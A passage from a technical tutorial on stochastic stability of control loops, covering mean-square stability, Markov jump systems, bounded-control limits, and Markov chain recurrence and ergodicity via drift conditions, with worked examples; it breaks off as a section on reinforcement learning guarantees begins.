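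If the system also has additive noise with covariance $W$, the recursion gains a constant term $W$. When the spectral radius of $M$ is below 1, $X_k$ then converges to a fixed matrix instead of zero. In one dimension the long-run mean square is $W/(1 - a_0^2 - \sigma^2)$, so multiplicative noise amplifies the effect of additive noise well before it makes the mean square unbounded.

### Markov jump systems

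The recursion relied on each step's noise being independent of the past. In a Markov jump system, the mode, such as "actuator working" or "actuator failed", tends to persist, so $x_k$ carries information about the current mode. A single second-moment matrix is therefore no longer enough to determine the next one.

The remedy is to keep one matrix per mode. Let $\theta_k$ be the mode at step $k$, $H_i$ the matrix that applies in mode $i$, and $p_{ij}$ the probability of moving from mode $i$ to mode $j$. Define $X_k^{(i)}$ as the expectation of $x_k x_k^\top$ counted only over runs that are in mode $i$ at step $k$. A run in mode $i$ has its state multiplied by $H_i$ and then moves to mode $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$, which gives

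$$X_{k+1}^{(j)} = \sum_i p_{ij}\, H_i X_k^{(i)} H_i^\top.$$

When we stack all these matrices into one vector, the recursion is again multiplication by a fixed matrix. The system is mean-square stable exactly when the spectral radius of that matrix is below 1.

Take a scalar system that multiplies $x$ by 1.2 in one mode and by 0.5 in the other. If each step draws the mode afresh with equal chances, the mean square changes by a factor of $(1.44 + 0.25)/2 = 0.845$ per step. Now let each mode persist with probability 0.9. The two mean squares, one per mode, follow the matrix

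$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \times 1.44 & 0.1 \times 0.25 \\ 0.1 \times 1.44 & 0.9 \times 0.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.296 & 0.025 \\ 0.144 & 0.225 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose larger eigenvalue is about 1.30. The mean square grows by 30% per step, even though the system still spends half its time in each mode.

Runs that never leave the expanding mode are enough to explain this. Their share is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and their squared distance by 1.44, so their contribution to the mean square grows by a factor of about 1.3 per step. The distance in a typical run still shrinks in the long run, by a factor of $\sqrt{1.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.77$ per step in both cases. The eigenvalue crosses 1 when the persistence probability $p$ is $0.64/0.97 \approx 0.66$, which corresponds to an average stay of about three steps in a mode. An engineer who measured only the fraction of time the actuator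 is failed, and not how long each failure lasts, could not tell whether the loop is mean-square stable.

The matching Lyapunov function has to depend on the Markov chain's full state $(x, \theta)$, including the mode $\theta$. The function $V = x^2$ fails even with independent switching, because $x^2$ always rises in the expanding mode. Instead, let $V = 1.44\,x^2$ in the expanding mode and $V = 0.25\,x^2$ in the contracting one. From the expanding mode, $x^2$ grows to $1.44\,x^2$ and the next mode's weight averages 0.845, so the expected next value of $V$ is 0.845 times its current value. The same calculation works from the contracting mode.

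### Nonlinear systems

For a nonlinear closed loop the second moments usually do not obey a recursion of their own, because $\mathbb{E}\|x_{k+1}\|^2$ depends on the whole distribution of $x_k$. A Lyapunov function gets round this with inequalities. Suppose there are positive constants $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and a constant $d \ge 0$ such that, for every state $x$,

$$a_1\|x\|^2 \le V(x) \le a_2\|x\|^2,$$

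$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x\big] - V(x) \le -a_3\|x\|^2 + d.$$

Then the loop is globally mean-square bounded, and if $d = 0$ it is globally and exponentially mean-square stable.

The proof takes three steps. First, $V(x) \le a_2\|x\|^2$ means that $-a_3\|x\|^2 \le -(a_3/a_2)V(x)$, which turns the second condition into a proportional decrease:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k\big] \le \rho\, V(x_k) + d, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{a_3}{a_2}.$$

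The factor $\rho$ cannot be negative, since otherwise the right-hand side would be negative for large $x_k$ while $V$ never is. Next, average over $x_k$ and apply the inequality repeatedly. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}V(x_k) \le \rho^k V(x_0) + d\,(1 + \rho + \dots + \rho^{k-1}) \le \rho^k V(x_0) + \frac{d}{1-\rho}.$$

Finally, the lower bound on $V$ converts this into a statement about distance:

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2 \le \frac{a_2}{a_1}\,\rho^k\,\|x_0\|^2 + \frac{d}{a_1(1-\rho)}.$$

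With $d = 0$, only the geometric term remains. With $d > 0$, the last term bounds the long-run mean square.

For example, let $x_{k+1} = 0.8\sin x_k + 0.5\,z_k x_k$ with $z_k$ standard normal. Since $|\sin x| \le |x|$, the expected next value of $V = x^2$ is at most $(0.64 + 0.25)\,x^2 = 0.89\,x^2$, so the loop is exponentially mean-square stable. The bound with $d > 0$ can be sharp. For the doubling system with additive noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the controller $u = -1.5x$, taking $V = x^2$ gives $\rho = 0.25$ and $d = \sigma^2$. The bound then tends to $\frac{4}{3}\sigma^2$, which is the exact limit of the mean square.

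The ratio $a_2/a_1$ serves as the constant $\alpha$ in the definition of exponential stability. For the loop whose state reached 387 units from the target, the ratio is therefore at least about 150,000 for every $V$ that meets the conditions.

The second step uses the decrease condition at every state the chain might visit, so a condition that holds only in a region around the target is not enough if a run can leave that region.

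### Which growth conditions are necessary?

Inequalities on the expected change of $V$ are called drift conditions, and weaker ones are enough to show that a Markov chain keeps returning to a bounded region. It is tempting to weaken the conditions for mean-square results too. Schoellig and colleagues state a more general theorem in their tutorial. They let $V$ lie between any two continuous functions of $\|x\|$ that start at zero and increase without limit, and they require

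$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k\big] - V(x_k) \le -c(x_k) + d,$$

where the stage cost $c$ is positive definite. They conclude that the loop is mean-square bounded and, when $d = 0$, that the expected distance $\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|$ tends to zero. In this generality neither conclusion follows.

The unreliable actuator with $u_k = -x_k$ is a counterexample. At each step, $x$ is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The function $V(x) = \sqrt{|x|}$ meets the growth conditions. Since the average of $\sqrt{1.5}$ and $\sqrt{0.5}$ is 0.966, $V$ falls by 3.4% per step in expectation, and the inequality holds with $d = 0$ and $c(x) = 0.034\sqrt{|x|}$. But the mean square grows by 25% per step, and the expected distance from the origin stays at $|x_0|$. Rare, very large values of $|x|$ dominate the mean square but contribute much less to the expectation of $V$, because the square root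 grows slowly.

The theorem still fails with a quadratic $V$ if $c$ can be any function that is positive away from zero. Consider the random walk $x_{k+1} = x_k + w_k$, whose noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. With $V = x^2$, the expected change in $V$ is always $\sigma^2$, so the inequality holds with $d = 2\sigma^2$ and the stage cost $c(x) = \sigma^2 \min(1, x^2)$. But the mean square is $x_0^2 + k\sigma^2$, which grows without bound. The stage cost never exceeds $\sigma^2$, so it cannot outweigh $d$ however far the state is from zero.

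The theorem proved above rules out both counterexamples by requiring $V$ to lie between two multiples of $\|x\|^2$ and the cost to be at least a multiple of $\|x\|^2$. If $d = 0$, the condition on the cost is enough by itself, because summing the inequality over all steps bounds $\sum_k \mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2$ by $V(x_0)/a_3$. Quadratic Lyapunov functions and quadratic costs, the usual choice in control, meet these conditions automatically. A neural network trained to serve as $V$ is not guaranteed to satisfy the bounds on $V$, so its designer has to build them in.

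### How much uncertainty can a controller overcome?

So far the controller was given, but for a scalar system with random coefficients there may be no controller that works. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977) showed in *The uncertainty threshold principle* that the problem of minimising a quadratic cost over an infinite horizon for such a system has no solution once the uncertainty passes a definite threshold. Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, relate the same threshold to mean-square stability. They had economic policy in mind, with random coefficients representing unpredictable changes in the economy's multipliers.

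Let

$$x_{k+1} = a_k x_k + b_k u_k,$$

where the pair $(a_k, b_k)$ is random and independent from step to step. The controller knows the distribution of the pair and the current state, but has to choose $u_k$ before the pair is drawn. Given everything that has happened so far, the expected next square is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{k+1}^2 \mid \text{past}] = \mathbb{E}[a^2]\,x_k^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[ab]\,x_k u_k + \mathbb{E}[b^2]\,u_k^2.$$

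Complete the square in $u_k$:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{k+1}^2 \mid \text{past}] = m\,x_k^2 + \mathbb{E}[b^2]\left(u_k + \frac{\mathbb{E}[ab]}{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}\,x_k\right)^2, \qquad m = \mathbb{E}[a^2] - \frac{(\mathbb{E}[ab])^2}{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}.$$

The best choice of $u_k$ makes the bracket zero, and the mean square is then multiplied by $m$ at each step. Ku and colleagues conclude that a linear controller can stabilise the system in mean square if and only if $m < 1$. The completed square also shows that $\mathbb{E}x_{k+1}^2 \ge m\,\mathbb{E}x_k^2$ however the controller picks $u_k$, so even a neural network with a perfect memory of the run is subject to the same limit. More experience would not help, because past draws contain no information about the next one.

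If $a$ is a fixed number and only the gain $b$ is random, with mean $\bar b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$, the threshold becomes

$$m = \frac{a^2 \sigma_b^2}{\bar b^2 + \sigma_b^2} < 1 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad a^2 < 1 + \frac{\bar b^2}{\sigma_b^2}.$$

For the doubling system with a gain of 0.5 or 1.5, this gives $m = 4 \times 0.25/1.25 = 0.8$, and the best feedback gain is $2/1.25 = 1.6$. So the controller with $K = 1.6$ was already the best possible by this measure. If the actuator's error exceeds about 58%, no controller can stop the mean square from growing. For example, an error of 60%, with gains of 0.4 or 1.6, gives $m \approx 1.06$.

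The limit is specific to mean-square stability. With gains of 0.4 or 1.6, the controller $u_k = -1.25\,x_k$ still brings the state exactly to zero with probability one.

A similar threshold appears when a controller sends its commands over an unreliable network. Suppose each command arrives with probability $q$ and otherwise has no effect, so $b$ is 1 or 0. Then $m = a^2(1-q)$, and the doubling system can be made mean-square stable only if more than 75% of commands arrive. *Mean-square boundedness of stochastic networked control systems with bounded control inputs* (Chatterjee, Amin and colleagues, 2010) describes a threshold of this kind as perhaps the best-known result about control over lossy channels. That result assumes the control input can be arbitrarily large.

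### Why a limited control is not enough

Real actuators have a maximum force. Many neural controllers build such a limit into the network, for instance with a final layer whose output always lies between −1 and 1. Without noise, the consequences are well known. Ramponi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *Attaining mean square boundedness of a marginally stable stochastic linear system*, recall that bounded feedback can globally stabilise a discrete-time linear system only if no eigenvalue of its matrix exceeds 1 in size. The reason is easy to see in one dimension. Let

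$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad a > 1, \quad |u_k| \le U,$$

and set $w_k = 0$ for the moment. At the distance $L = U/(a-1)$, full counterforce just holds the state in place, because $aL - U = L$. From any start further out, the state runs away whatever the controller does.

With Gaussian noise, a start close to the target doesn't help, because every state has some chance of landing beyond $L$ at the next step. To turn this into a proof, let $y_k = \max(x_k - L,\, 0)$ be the excess over $L$. Whatever the controller does,

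$$\mathbb{E}[x_{k+1} - L \mid \text{past}] \ge a x_k - U - L = a(x_k - L).$$

The expected value of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expected values, so $\mathbb{E}[y_{k+1} \mid \text{past}] \ge a\,y_k$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\,y_k \ge a^{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,y_1.$$

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so $\mathbb{E}\,y_1 > 0$ from any starting state. The expected excess therefore tends to infinity, and so does the mean square.

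*On mean square boundedness of stochastic linear systems with bounded controls* (Chatterjee, Ramponi and colleagues, 2012) proves this for linear systems of any dimension with unbounded noise and at least one eigenvalue outside the unit circle. Nair and Evans had already argued for it in 2004. The result covers every controller with saturated outputs, regardless of the network's size or training time. It also covers a network with unlimited outputs if the motor it drives has limited force.

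How much this matters depends on the size of the noise. For the doubling system, $L = U$. If $U$ is three standard deviations of the noise, a single disturbance carries the state from zero past $L$ in either direction with probability 0.27%, and a machine that runs all day will go out of control. If $U$ is ten standard deviations, the probability is about $10^{-23}$, so nobody will ever see this happen, even though the mean square still tends to infinity and the lower bound on the expected excess passes one standard deviation by step 82.

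The theorem also concerns linear models. A real pole that falls over ends up hanging, so its angle stops growing, whereas the angle in the linear model would grow forever. The real pole will still eventually fall if the disturbances are Gaussian and the force is limited.

A controller with limited force can keep the mean square bounded for some systems on the boundary between stable and unstable. Ramponi and colleagues consider the random walk $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k$ with a controller that moves the state towards zero by at most $r$. When the state is further than $r$ from zero, its distance falls in expectation by at least $r - \mathbb{E}\|w\|$ per step. This is a drift condition with $V = \|x\|$, which grows too slowly to control the mean square by itself. They therefore also assume that the noise has a bounded fourth moment, which limits how often very large jumps occur. The walk is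 then mean-square bounded whenever $r$ exceeds the average size of the noise. The 2012 paper shows that for marginally stable systems, which neither grow nor shrink by themselves, any non-zero force limit is enough with a suitable controller.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that a scalar random walk can be made mean-square stable over a lossy network with any non-zero probability $q$ of a command arriving, provided that the force limit exceeds the average noise divided by $q$. An arbitrarily small $q$ is not enough for a system that doubles its distance from the origin at each step.

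When the noise has a maximum size, a controller with limited force can sometimes keep an unstable system bounded. If $w_k$ is $+W$ or $-W$ with equal chance and $U \ge 2W$, the controller $u_k = -2x_k$ keeps the doubling system within $W$ of zero from every start in that range. With less force this may be impossible. Cetinkaya and Kishida (2020), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning Bounded Average-Moment Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, limit only the average of $\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2$ over time, which allows occasional large pushes. For the scalar system, their condition means that the mean square diverges if this average stays below $(a^2 - 1)\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For the doubling system this threshold is $3\sigma^2$, so with noise of $\pm W$ the mean square diverges under any force limit below about $1.73\,W$. The threshold cannot be raised, because the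 controller $u = -1.5x$ keeps the mean square bounded with a long-run average of exactly $1.5^2 \times \frac{4}{3}\sigma^2 = 3\sigma^2$.

Cetinkaya and Kishida also simulated a linearised cart and pendulum with bounded random disturbances and a control limited to a magnitude of 0.5. They used an existing controller that provably keeps the state bounded when the initial state and the disturbances are small enough. With the smaller of two noise levels, the estimated mean square stayed bounded over the 100 steps they plotted. With the larger one, it stayed small until about step 30 because the runs began at the target and the control had not yet reached its limit. The control then saturated in some runs and the mean square rose sharply, which a test that stopped at step 25 would have missed.

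## What does the theory of Markov chains mean by stability?

In control theory, a stable system settles at its target. A Markov chain with persistent noise never settles, so probabilists instead require that the chain keep returning to the same region and that the distribution of its state approach a fixed limit. Meyn and Tweedie (1992), in *Stability of Markovian Processes I*, use "stability" as a common name for these properties. They note that the word was rare in the Markov chain literature and that for dynamical systems it usually means convergence to a fixed point. The difference matters for a controller because a closed loop can be stable in the probabilists' sense while the mean square of its state grows without bound.

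### From queues to general state spaces

The drift conditions of this theory come from the study of queues. Foster (1953), in *On the Stochastic Matrices Associated with Certain Queuing Processes*, gave general criteria for chains with countably many states, such as a chain that tracks the number of people in a queue. He applied them to queues for which David Kendall had already found most of the results by direct methods.

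In the 1960s, Harold Kushner extended Lyapunov's method to random systems by treating the Lyapunov function as a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current one. Rafail Khasminskii developed a stability theory for stochastic differential equations, in which time is continuous, and his book on it appeared in English in 1980. Meyn and Tweedie then extended Foster's criteria to general state spaces, including the space of four continuous variables that describe a cart and pole. Their book *Markov Chains and Stochastic Stability* (1993) covers the discrete-time theory, and *Stability of Markovian Processes III* (1993) gives the continuous-time versions of the criteria.

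### Irreducibility and recurrence

A chain is **irreducible** if it has some chance of reaching the same regions from every start. Formally, there must be a non-zero measure $\varphi$ such that, from every state, the chain has a positive probability of reaching every set $A$ with $\varphi(A) > 0$. For example, suppose a controller can balance a pole but not swing it up. If the disturbances never exceed some small size, an upright pole never falls and a hanging pole never rises. The long-run behaviour then depends on the start, so the chain is not irreducible. Gaussian disturbances to all four numbers in the state make it irreducible, because they have no maximum size and can very rarely knock the pole down or throw it back up.

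An irreducible chain is **Harris recurrent** if, wherever it starts, it visits each of these regions infinitely often with probability one. A simple queue can be irreducible without being recurrent. Suppose that at each step one person joins with probability $p$, and otherwise one person leaves if anyone is there. With $p = 0.6$ the queue tends to grow, and each time it is empty there is a 20% chance that it will never be empty again.

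With $p = 0.5$ an empty queue becomes empty again with probability one, but the expected wait is infinite. With $p = 0.4$ the expected wait is three steps. The chain is then **positive Harris recurrent**, which means that it is Harris recurrent and has a stationary distribution $\pi$, one that a step of the chain leaves unchanged:

$$\pi(A) = \int P(x, A)\, \pi(dx) \quad \text{for every set } A.$$

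For the queue, the flow from $n$ people to $n+1$ must equal the flow back, so $0.4\,\pi(n) = 0.6\,\pi(n+1)$. This gives $\pi(n) = \frac13\left(\frac23\right)^n$. The queue is empty a third of the time, which agrees with a return every three steps. It holds two people on average.

A recurrent chain keeps returning to bad states as well as good ones. The queue with $p = 0.4$ will exceed 100 people infinitely often, although only on about two steps in $10^{18}$.

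### Ergodicity

The next demand is that the distribution of the state should converge. The usual measure of closeness is the total variation distance, which Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, define as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$\|\mu - \nu\| = \sup_A |\mu(A) - \nu(A)|.$$

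A chain is **ergodic** if the distribution $\mu_k$ of its state converges to $\pi$ in this distance from every start. Positive recurrence isn't enough for this. A switch that flips between "on" and "off" at every step has a stationary distribution with half the probability on each, but if it starts at "on", it is on at every even step and off at every odd step, so $\mu_k$ doesn't converge. A positive Harris recurrent chain is ergodic if it is also aperiodic, meaning that it has no such cycles.

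An ergodic chain is **geometrically ergodic** if it converges at a geometric rate, meaning that $\|\mu_k - \pi\| \le R(x_0)\,\rho^k$ for some $\rho < 1$ and some finite $R(x_0)$. The queue with $p = 0.4$ is geometrically ergodic. A chain can also be ergodic without converging geometrically. For example, suppose a machine processes one job after another, and the state is the number of steps left on the current job. Each new job takes $n$ steps with probability proportional to $1/n^5$. The average job takes 1.04 steps, but the probability of a long job decreases more slowly than exponentially with its length. If a job ends at step 0, the probability that another ends at step $k$ approaches its long-run value with an error roughly proportional to $1/k^3$, which is slower than any geometric rate.

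### Drift conditions and the exceptional set

Each kind of recurrence has a matching inequality for the expected change of a non-negative function $V$. The inequality has to hold only outside an exceptional set $A$, usually a bounded region around the target.

| Condition on $\mathbb{E}[V(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x]$ for $x$ outside $A$ | Conclusion | Queue and a suitable $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| at most $V(x)$, where $V$ grows without limit | Harris recurrence | $p = 0.5$, $V(n) = n$ |
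| at most $V(x) - \epsilon$ | positive Harris recurrence | $p = 0.4$, $V(n) = n$ |
| at most $\lambda V(x)$, with $\lambda < 1$ and $V \ge 1$ | geometric ergodicity, if aperiodic | $p = 0.4$, $V(n) = 1.22^n$, $\lambda \approx 0.98$ |

The condition in the middle row is Foster's. *Self-similar scaling limits of Markov chains on the positive integers* (2014) restates the result that an irreducible chain on a countable state space is positive recurrent if and only if some $V$, some finite set $A$ and some $\epsilon > 0$ satisfy this condition and the expected next value of $V$ is finite on $A$.

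To see why the drift bounds the return time, start at a state $x$ outside $A$ and let $\tau$ be the first step at which the chain is in $A$. Until then, every step lowers the expected value of $V$ by at least $\epsilon$. Stop the chain at step $n$ or on entry to $A$, whichever comes first. Since $V$ is never negative,

$$0 \le \mathbb{E}\,V\big(x_{\min(\tau,n)}\big) \le V(x) - \epsilon\, \mathbb{E}\min(\tau, n).$$

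Letting $n$ grow gives $\mathbb{E}\,\tau \le V(x)/\epsilon$. If the chain starts inside $A$, it takes one step first, so its expected return time is at most $1 + \mathbb{E}[V(x_1)]/\epsilon$. Meyn and Tweedie derive the same bound from a discrete form of Dynkin's formula, in which the expected value of $V$ at a random stopping time equals its starting value plus the expected sum of its one-step changes. In the queue with $p = 0.4$, $V(n) = n$ falls by 0.2 per step on average, so both bounds are exact. On average, the queue takes $5n$ steps to clear $n$ people, and an empty queue takes $1 + 0.4/0.2 = 3$ steps to be empty again.

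With the geometric condition, the same argument applied to $\lambda^{-k}V(x_k)$ gives $\Pr(\tau > n) \le V(x)\lambda^n$, so long absences from $A$ are exponentially rare.

The exceptional set is unavoidable. If $V$ fell by at least $\epsilon$ in expectation at every state, its expected value after $k$ steps would be at most $V(x_0) - \epsilon k$, which eventually becomes negative, but $V$ is never negative. $V$ is smallest at the target, so additive noise can only raise it there. The theorem for mean-square stability in the last section needed no exceptional set because its required decrease, $a_3\|x\|^2$, is zero at the target.

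From inside $A$, the chain might still jump so far out that its expected return time is infinite, even though it is certain to return. To prevent this, *Foster-type criteria for Markov chains on general spaces* requires that the chain not go too far when it leaves $A$, which means that the expected next value of $V$ must be bounded on $A$.

The other danger is that $A$ contains parts that the chain cannot move between, as with the upright and the hanging pole under small disturbances. Meyn and Tweedie exclude this by requiring $A$ to be *petite*, which means that after a suitable number of steps, possibly random, the distributions of the chain from all the points of $A$ have a part in common. For $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + w_k$ with standard normal noise, the interval from −1 to 1 is petite because the next-step distributions from its points share about 62% of their probability. Each time the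 chain visits the interval, its next state therefore has about a 62% chance of coming from a distribution that does not depend on the position within the interval. These repeated fresh starts make the distribution converge. For a linear system with noise that has a continuous density, all bounded sets are petite if the noise can push the state in every direction over several steps.

### A quadratic drift gives both kinds of stability

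In the last section, mean-square boundedness followed from a quadratic $V$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k] \le \rho\,V(x_k) + d, \qquad \rho < 1.$$

Wherever $V(x) > 2d/(1-\rho)$, we have $d < \frac{1-\rho}{2}V(x)$, so the right-hand side is below $\frac{1+\rho}{2}V(x)$. With a slightly larger exceptional set and $\lambda$, this is the geometric drift condition for $V + 1$. If the chain is aperiodic and its bounded sets are petite, the same inequality therefore implies both mean-square boundedness and geometric ergodicity.

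The simplest example is $x_{k+1} = a x_k + w_k$ with $|a| < 1$ and independent noise of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The mean square $v_k = \mathbb{E}\,x_k^2$ satisfies $v_{k+1} = a^2 v_k + \sigma^2$, and setting $v_{k+1} = v_k = v$ gives

$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{1 - a^2}, \qquad v_k - v = a^{2k}(x_0^2 - v).$$

The mean is $a^k x_0$ and tends to zero, so $v$ is also the stationary variance. If the noise is Gaussian, the state is Gaussian at every step, and its distribution converges to a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v$.

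With $a = 0.9$, $\sigma = 1$ and $x_0 = 10$, the total variation distance to the limiting distribution is below 0.01 after 50 steps, so the starting point has almost no effect by then. The mean square, however, settles at 5.26, not zero. The loop is geometrically ergodic and mean-square bounded, but not mean-square stable.

### Kesten's theorem and an ergodic loop with infinite variance

The inequality in the drift condition controls only the average of $V$ itself, so a slowly growing $V$ can prove ergodicity without bounding the mean square. Adding noise to the closed loop that multiplies its state by 1.5 or 0.5 gives an example:

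$$x_{k+1} = a_k x_k + w_k, \qquad a_k = 1.5 \text{ or } 0.5 \text{ with equal chance},$$

where $w_k$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ and independent of everything else. Harry Kesten studied recursions of this form, with random matrices as multipliers, in 1973. Rhee, Ryu and Seo (2025), in *Exit Time Analysis For Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations*, list conditions under which there is exactly one stationary distribution. The long-run average growth rate of the product of the multipliers has to be negative, some positive power of the multiplier must have a finite mean, the noise must not be extremely heavy-tailed, and no state may be a fixed point. Here the growth rate is $\mathbb{E}\ln a = \frac12\ln 0.75 \approx -0.14$, and the other conditions plainly hold.

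The drift condition gives convergence as well. With $V(x) = \sqrt{|x|}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k\big] \le 0.966\,V(x_k) + \mathbb{E}\sqrt{|w_k|}.$$

The Gaussian noise makes bounded sets petite, so the chain is geometrically ergodic. This function was not enough to prove mean-square boundedness in the last section, but it is enough to prove geometric ergodicity.

Kesten's theorem also describes the tail of the stationary distribution. Suppose some $\alpha > 0$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}\,a^\alpha = 1$. Under further technical conditions, the stationary probability of a distance greater than $z$ is then approximately $C/z^\alpha$ for large $z$. One condition, given in *The Gaussian central limit theorem for a stationary time series* (2025), is that the logarithms of the multipliers are not all integer multiples of one number. The multipliers 1.5 and 0.5 satisfy this condition. Since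 $(1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1$, the exponent is $\alpha = 1$. With a tail of $C/z$, the mean distance is infinite, and so is the second moment.

Neither the multipliers nor the noise has a heavy tail, so the state's heavy tail has to come from long series of multiplications. A series of $n$ consecutive 1.5s has probability $2^{-n}$ and multiplies the state by $1.5^n$. These series alone would give a tail exponent of $\ln 2/\ln 1.5 \approx 1.71$, already too small for a finite variance, and series with a few 0.5s among the 1.5s lower it to 1. *Speculation and Power Law* (2016) describes the same mechanism in a model of market returns. In that model, the exponent depends only on the multipliers, and a power law requires some of them to exceed 1.

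The mean square confirms this without Kesten's theorem. It follows $v_{k+1} = 1.25\,v_k + \sigma^2$, so from a start at the target

$$\mathbb{E}\,x_k^2 = 4\sigma^2\,(1.25^k - 1),$$

which is about $343\sigma^2$ after 20 steps and 20 billion $\sigma^2$ after 100. The distribution converges while its second moment diverges, because ever rarer and larger excursions supply the growth. An engineer who plotted a histogram of many runs at step 50 and another at step 100 would see almost no difference between them.

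Rhee and colleagues calculate that, when the growth rate is negative, the mean time for such a chain to leave a ball of radius $R$ grows roughly like $R^\alpha$, under assumptions that this loop meets. Here it grows roughly in proportion to $R$, so moving the safety barriers ten times further out makes the mean time to the first crash only about ten times as long. By contrast, the purely additive loop $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + w_k$ is, in the long run, more than $10\sigma$ from the target on only about one step in $2 \times 10^{17}$.

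The exponent $\alpha$ also links Kesten's theorem to the mean-square test. Rhee and colleagues note that the moment factor, which is $\mathbb{E}|a|^s$ in one dimension, is below 1 when $0 < s < \alpha$ and above 1 when $s > \alpha$. The condition $\mathbb{E}\,a^2 < 1$ therefore holds exactly when $\alpha > 2$. Raising the controller gain for the unreliable actuator from 1 to 1.6 changes the multipliers to 1.2 and −0.4 and raises $\alpha$ to about 3.7. The stationary variance is then $5\sigma^2$, but the fourth moment is still infinite.

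### Convergence to a single point

Mean-square stability also implies that the distribution of the state converges to a point mass at the equilibrium $x = 0$, because the state converges to the equilibrium in probability. If the loop is globally mean-square stable, no other stationary distribution can exist. A chain that started from one would have to keep that distribution forever and also concentrate at zero, and it can't do both.

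Total variation is the wrong distance for this kind of convergence. The point mass gives the event $x = 0$ probability 1, so the total variation distance between it and the distribution of $x_k$ is

$$\|\mu_k - \delta_0\| = \Pr(x_k \ne 0),$$

where $\delta_0$ stands for the point mass. For the noise-free loop $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k$ with $x_0 = 1$, this distance is 1 at every step. After 100 steps the state is about $10^{-30}$ from the target, and in total variation it has made no progress. Convergence in this distance requires the run to hit the target exactly, with a probability that tends to one.

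The unreliable actuator without additive noise can fail in either direction:

- With gain 1.6, the loop is exponentially mean-square stable but not ergodic. Neither multiplier is zero, so a run that starts away from the target never lands on it.
- With gain 4 (multipliers 0 and −4), the loop is geometrically ergodic but not mean-square stable. Half of the remaining runs hit zero at every step, so the stationary distribution is the point mass at the target.

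A distance that accounts for how far apart the states are suits mean-square stability better. The Wasserstein distance of order 2 is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Turning $\mu_k$ into a point mass at zero requires moving all of its probability to zero, so the distance is exactly $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|x_k\|^2}$. Mean-square stability is therefore equivalent to convergence to the point mass in this distance.

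Irreducibility fails in these loops for the same reason. A chain that starts at an equilibrium never leaves it, so the only region the chain could reach from every start is the equilibrium itself. The loop is irreducible only if the chain has some chance of landing exactly there from every start. Most mean-square stable loops therefore fall outside Meyn and Tweedie's theorems for irreducible chains, which is a problem for learning methods that assume ergodicity. The theorems suit loops with persistent noise. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) accordingly proves a weakened form of recurrence, not convergence, for controllers that minimise a discounted cost.

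### Which property implies which

For noisy loops, there is one general implication from the mean square to recurrence. If the mean square stays bounded, then by Markov's inequality, a large enough ball contains most of the probability at all late times. Meyn and Tweedie call this boundedness in probability and show that it is equivalent to positive Harris recurrence when every bounded closed set is petite. The mean-square properties in the table refer to every starting state.

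| Property A | Property B | Does A imply B? | Does B imply A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric ergodicity | Ergodicity | Yes | No: the machine with job lengths proportional to $1/n^5$ |
| Ergodicity | Positive Harris recurrence | Yes | No: the switch that flips at every step |
| Positive Harris recurrence | Harris recurrence | Yes | No: the queue with $p = 0.5$ |
| Harris recurrence | Irreducibility | Yes | No: the queue with $p = 0.6$ |
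| Mean-square stability | Mean-square boundedness | Yes | No: $x_{k+1} = a x_k + w_k$ with $\lvert a\rvert < 1$ |
| Mean-square boundedness | Positive Harris recurrence | Only if bounded closed sets are petite; otherwise no: $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k$ | No: multipliers 1.5 and 0.5 with added noise |
| Mean-square boundedness | Geometric ergodicity | No: the machine with job lengths proportional to $1/n^5$ | No: multipliers 1.5 and 0.5 with added noise |
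| Mean-square stability | Ergodicity | No: multipliers 1.2 and −0.4 without added noise | No: multipliers 0 and −4 without added noise |

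## What does a guarantee on expected reward bound?

Most theorems in reinforcement learning concern the value $J_\pi(x)$ of a controller $\pi$, which is its expected discounted return from a starting state $x$. A typical theorem bounds the gap between the learned controller's value and $J_*(x)$, the highest value that any controller can reach from $x$.

### The usual theorems

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe several forms of guarantee. Some theorems bound the error of an estimated value function, usually its largest error over all starting states. Others bound the loss $J_* - J_\pi$ of the learned controller. A third group bounds regret, the total reward that an algorithm gives up while learning. Early results were asymptotic, describing what happens as the number of samples tends to infinity. Newer ones give a number of samples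 that is enough to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. In both cases, "convergence" refers to the behavior of an estimate or a controller as data accumulate, not to the state of the cart as time passes.

A recent theorem by Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, is about as sharp as such results get. It assumes finitely many states and actions, $S$ and $A$ in number, and known rewards between 0 and 1. For every pair of a state and an action, the learner draws $n$ independent samples of the next state. It builds an empirical model from the observed frequencies and looks for a controller whose value in that model is within $1/((1-\gamma)n)$ of the best possible from every state. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every such controller satisfies

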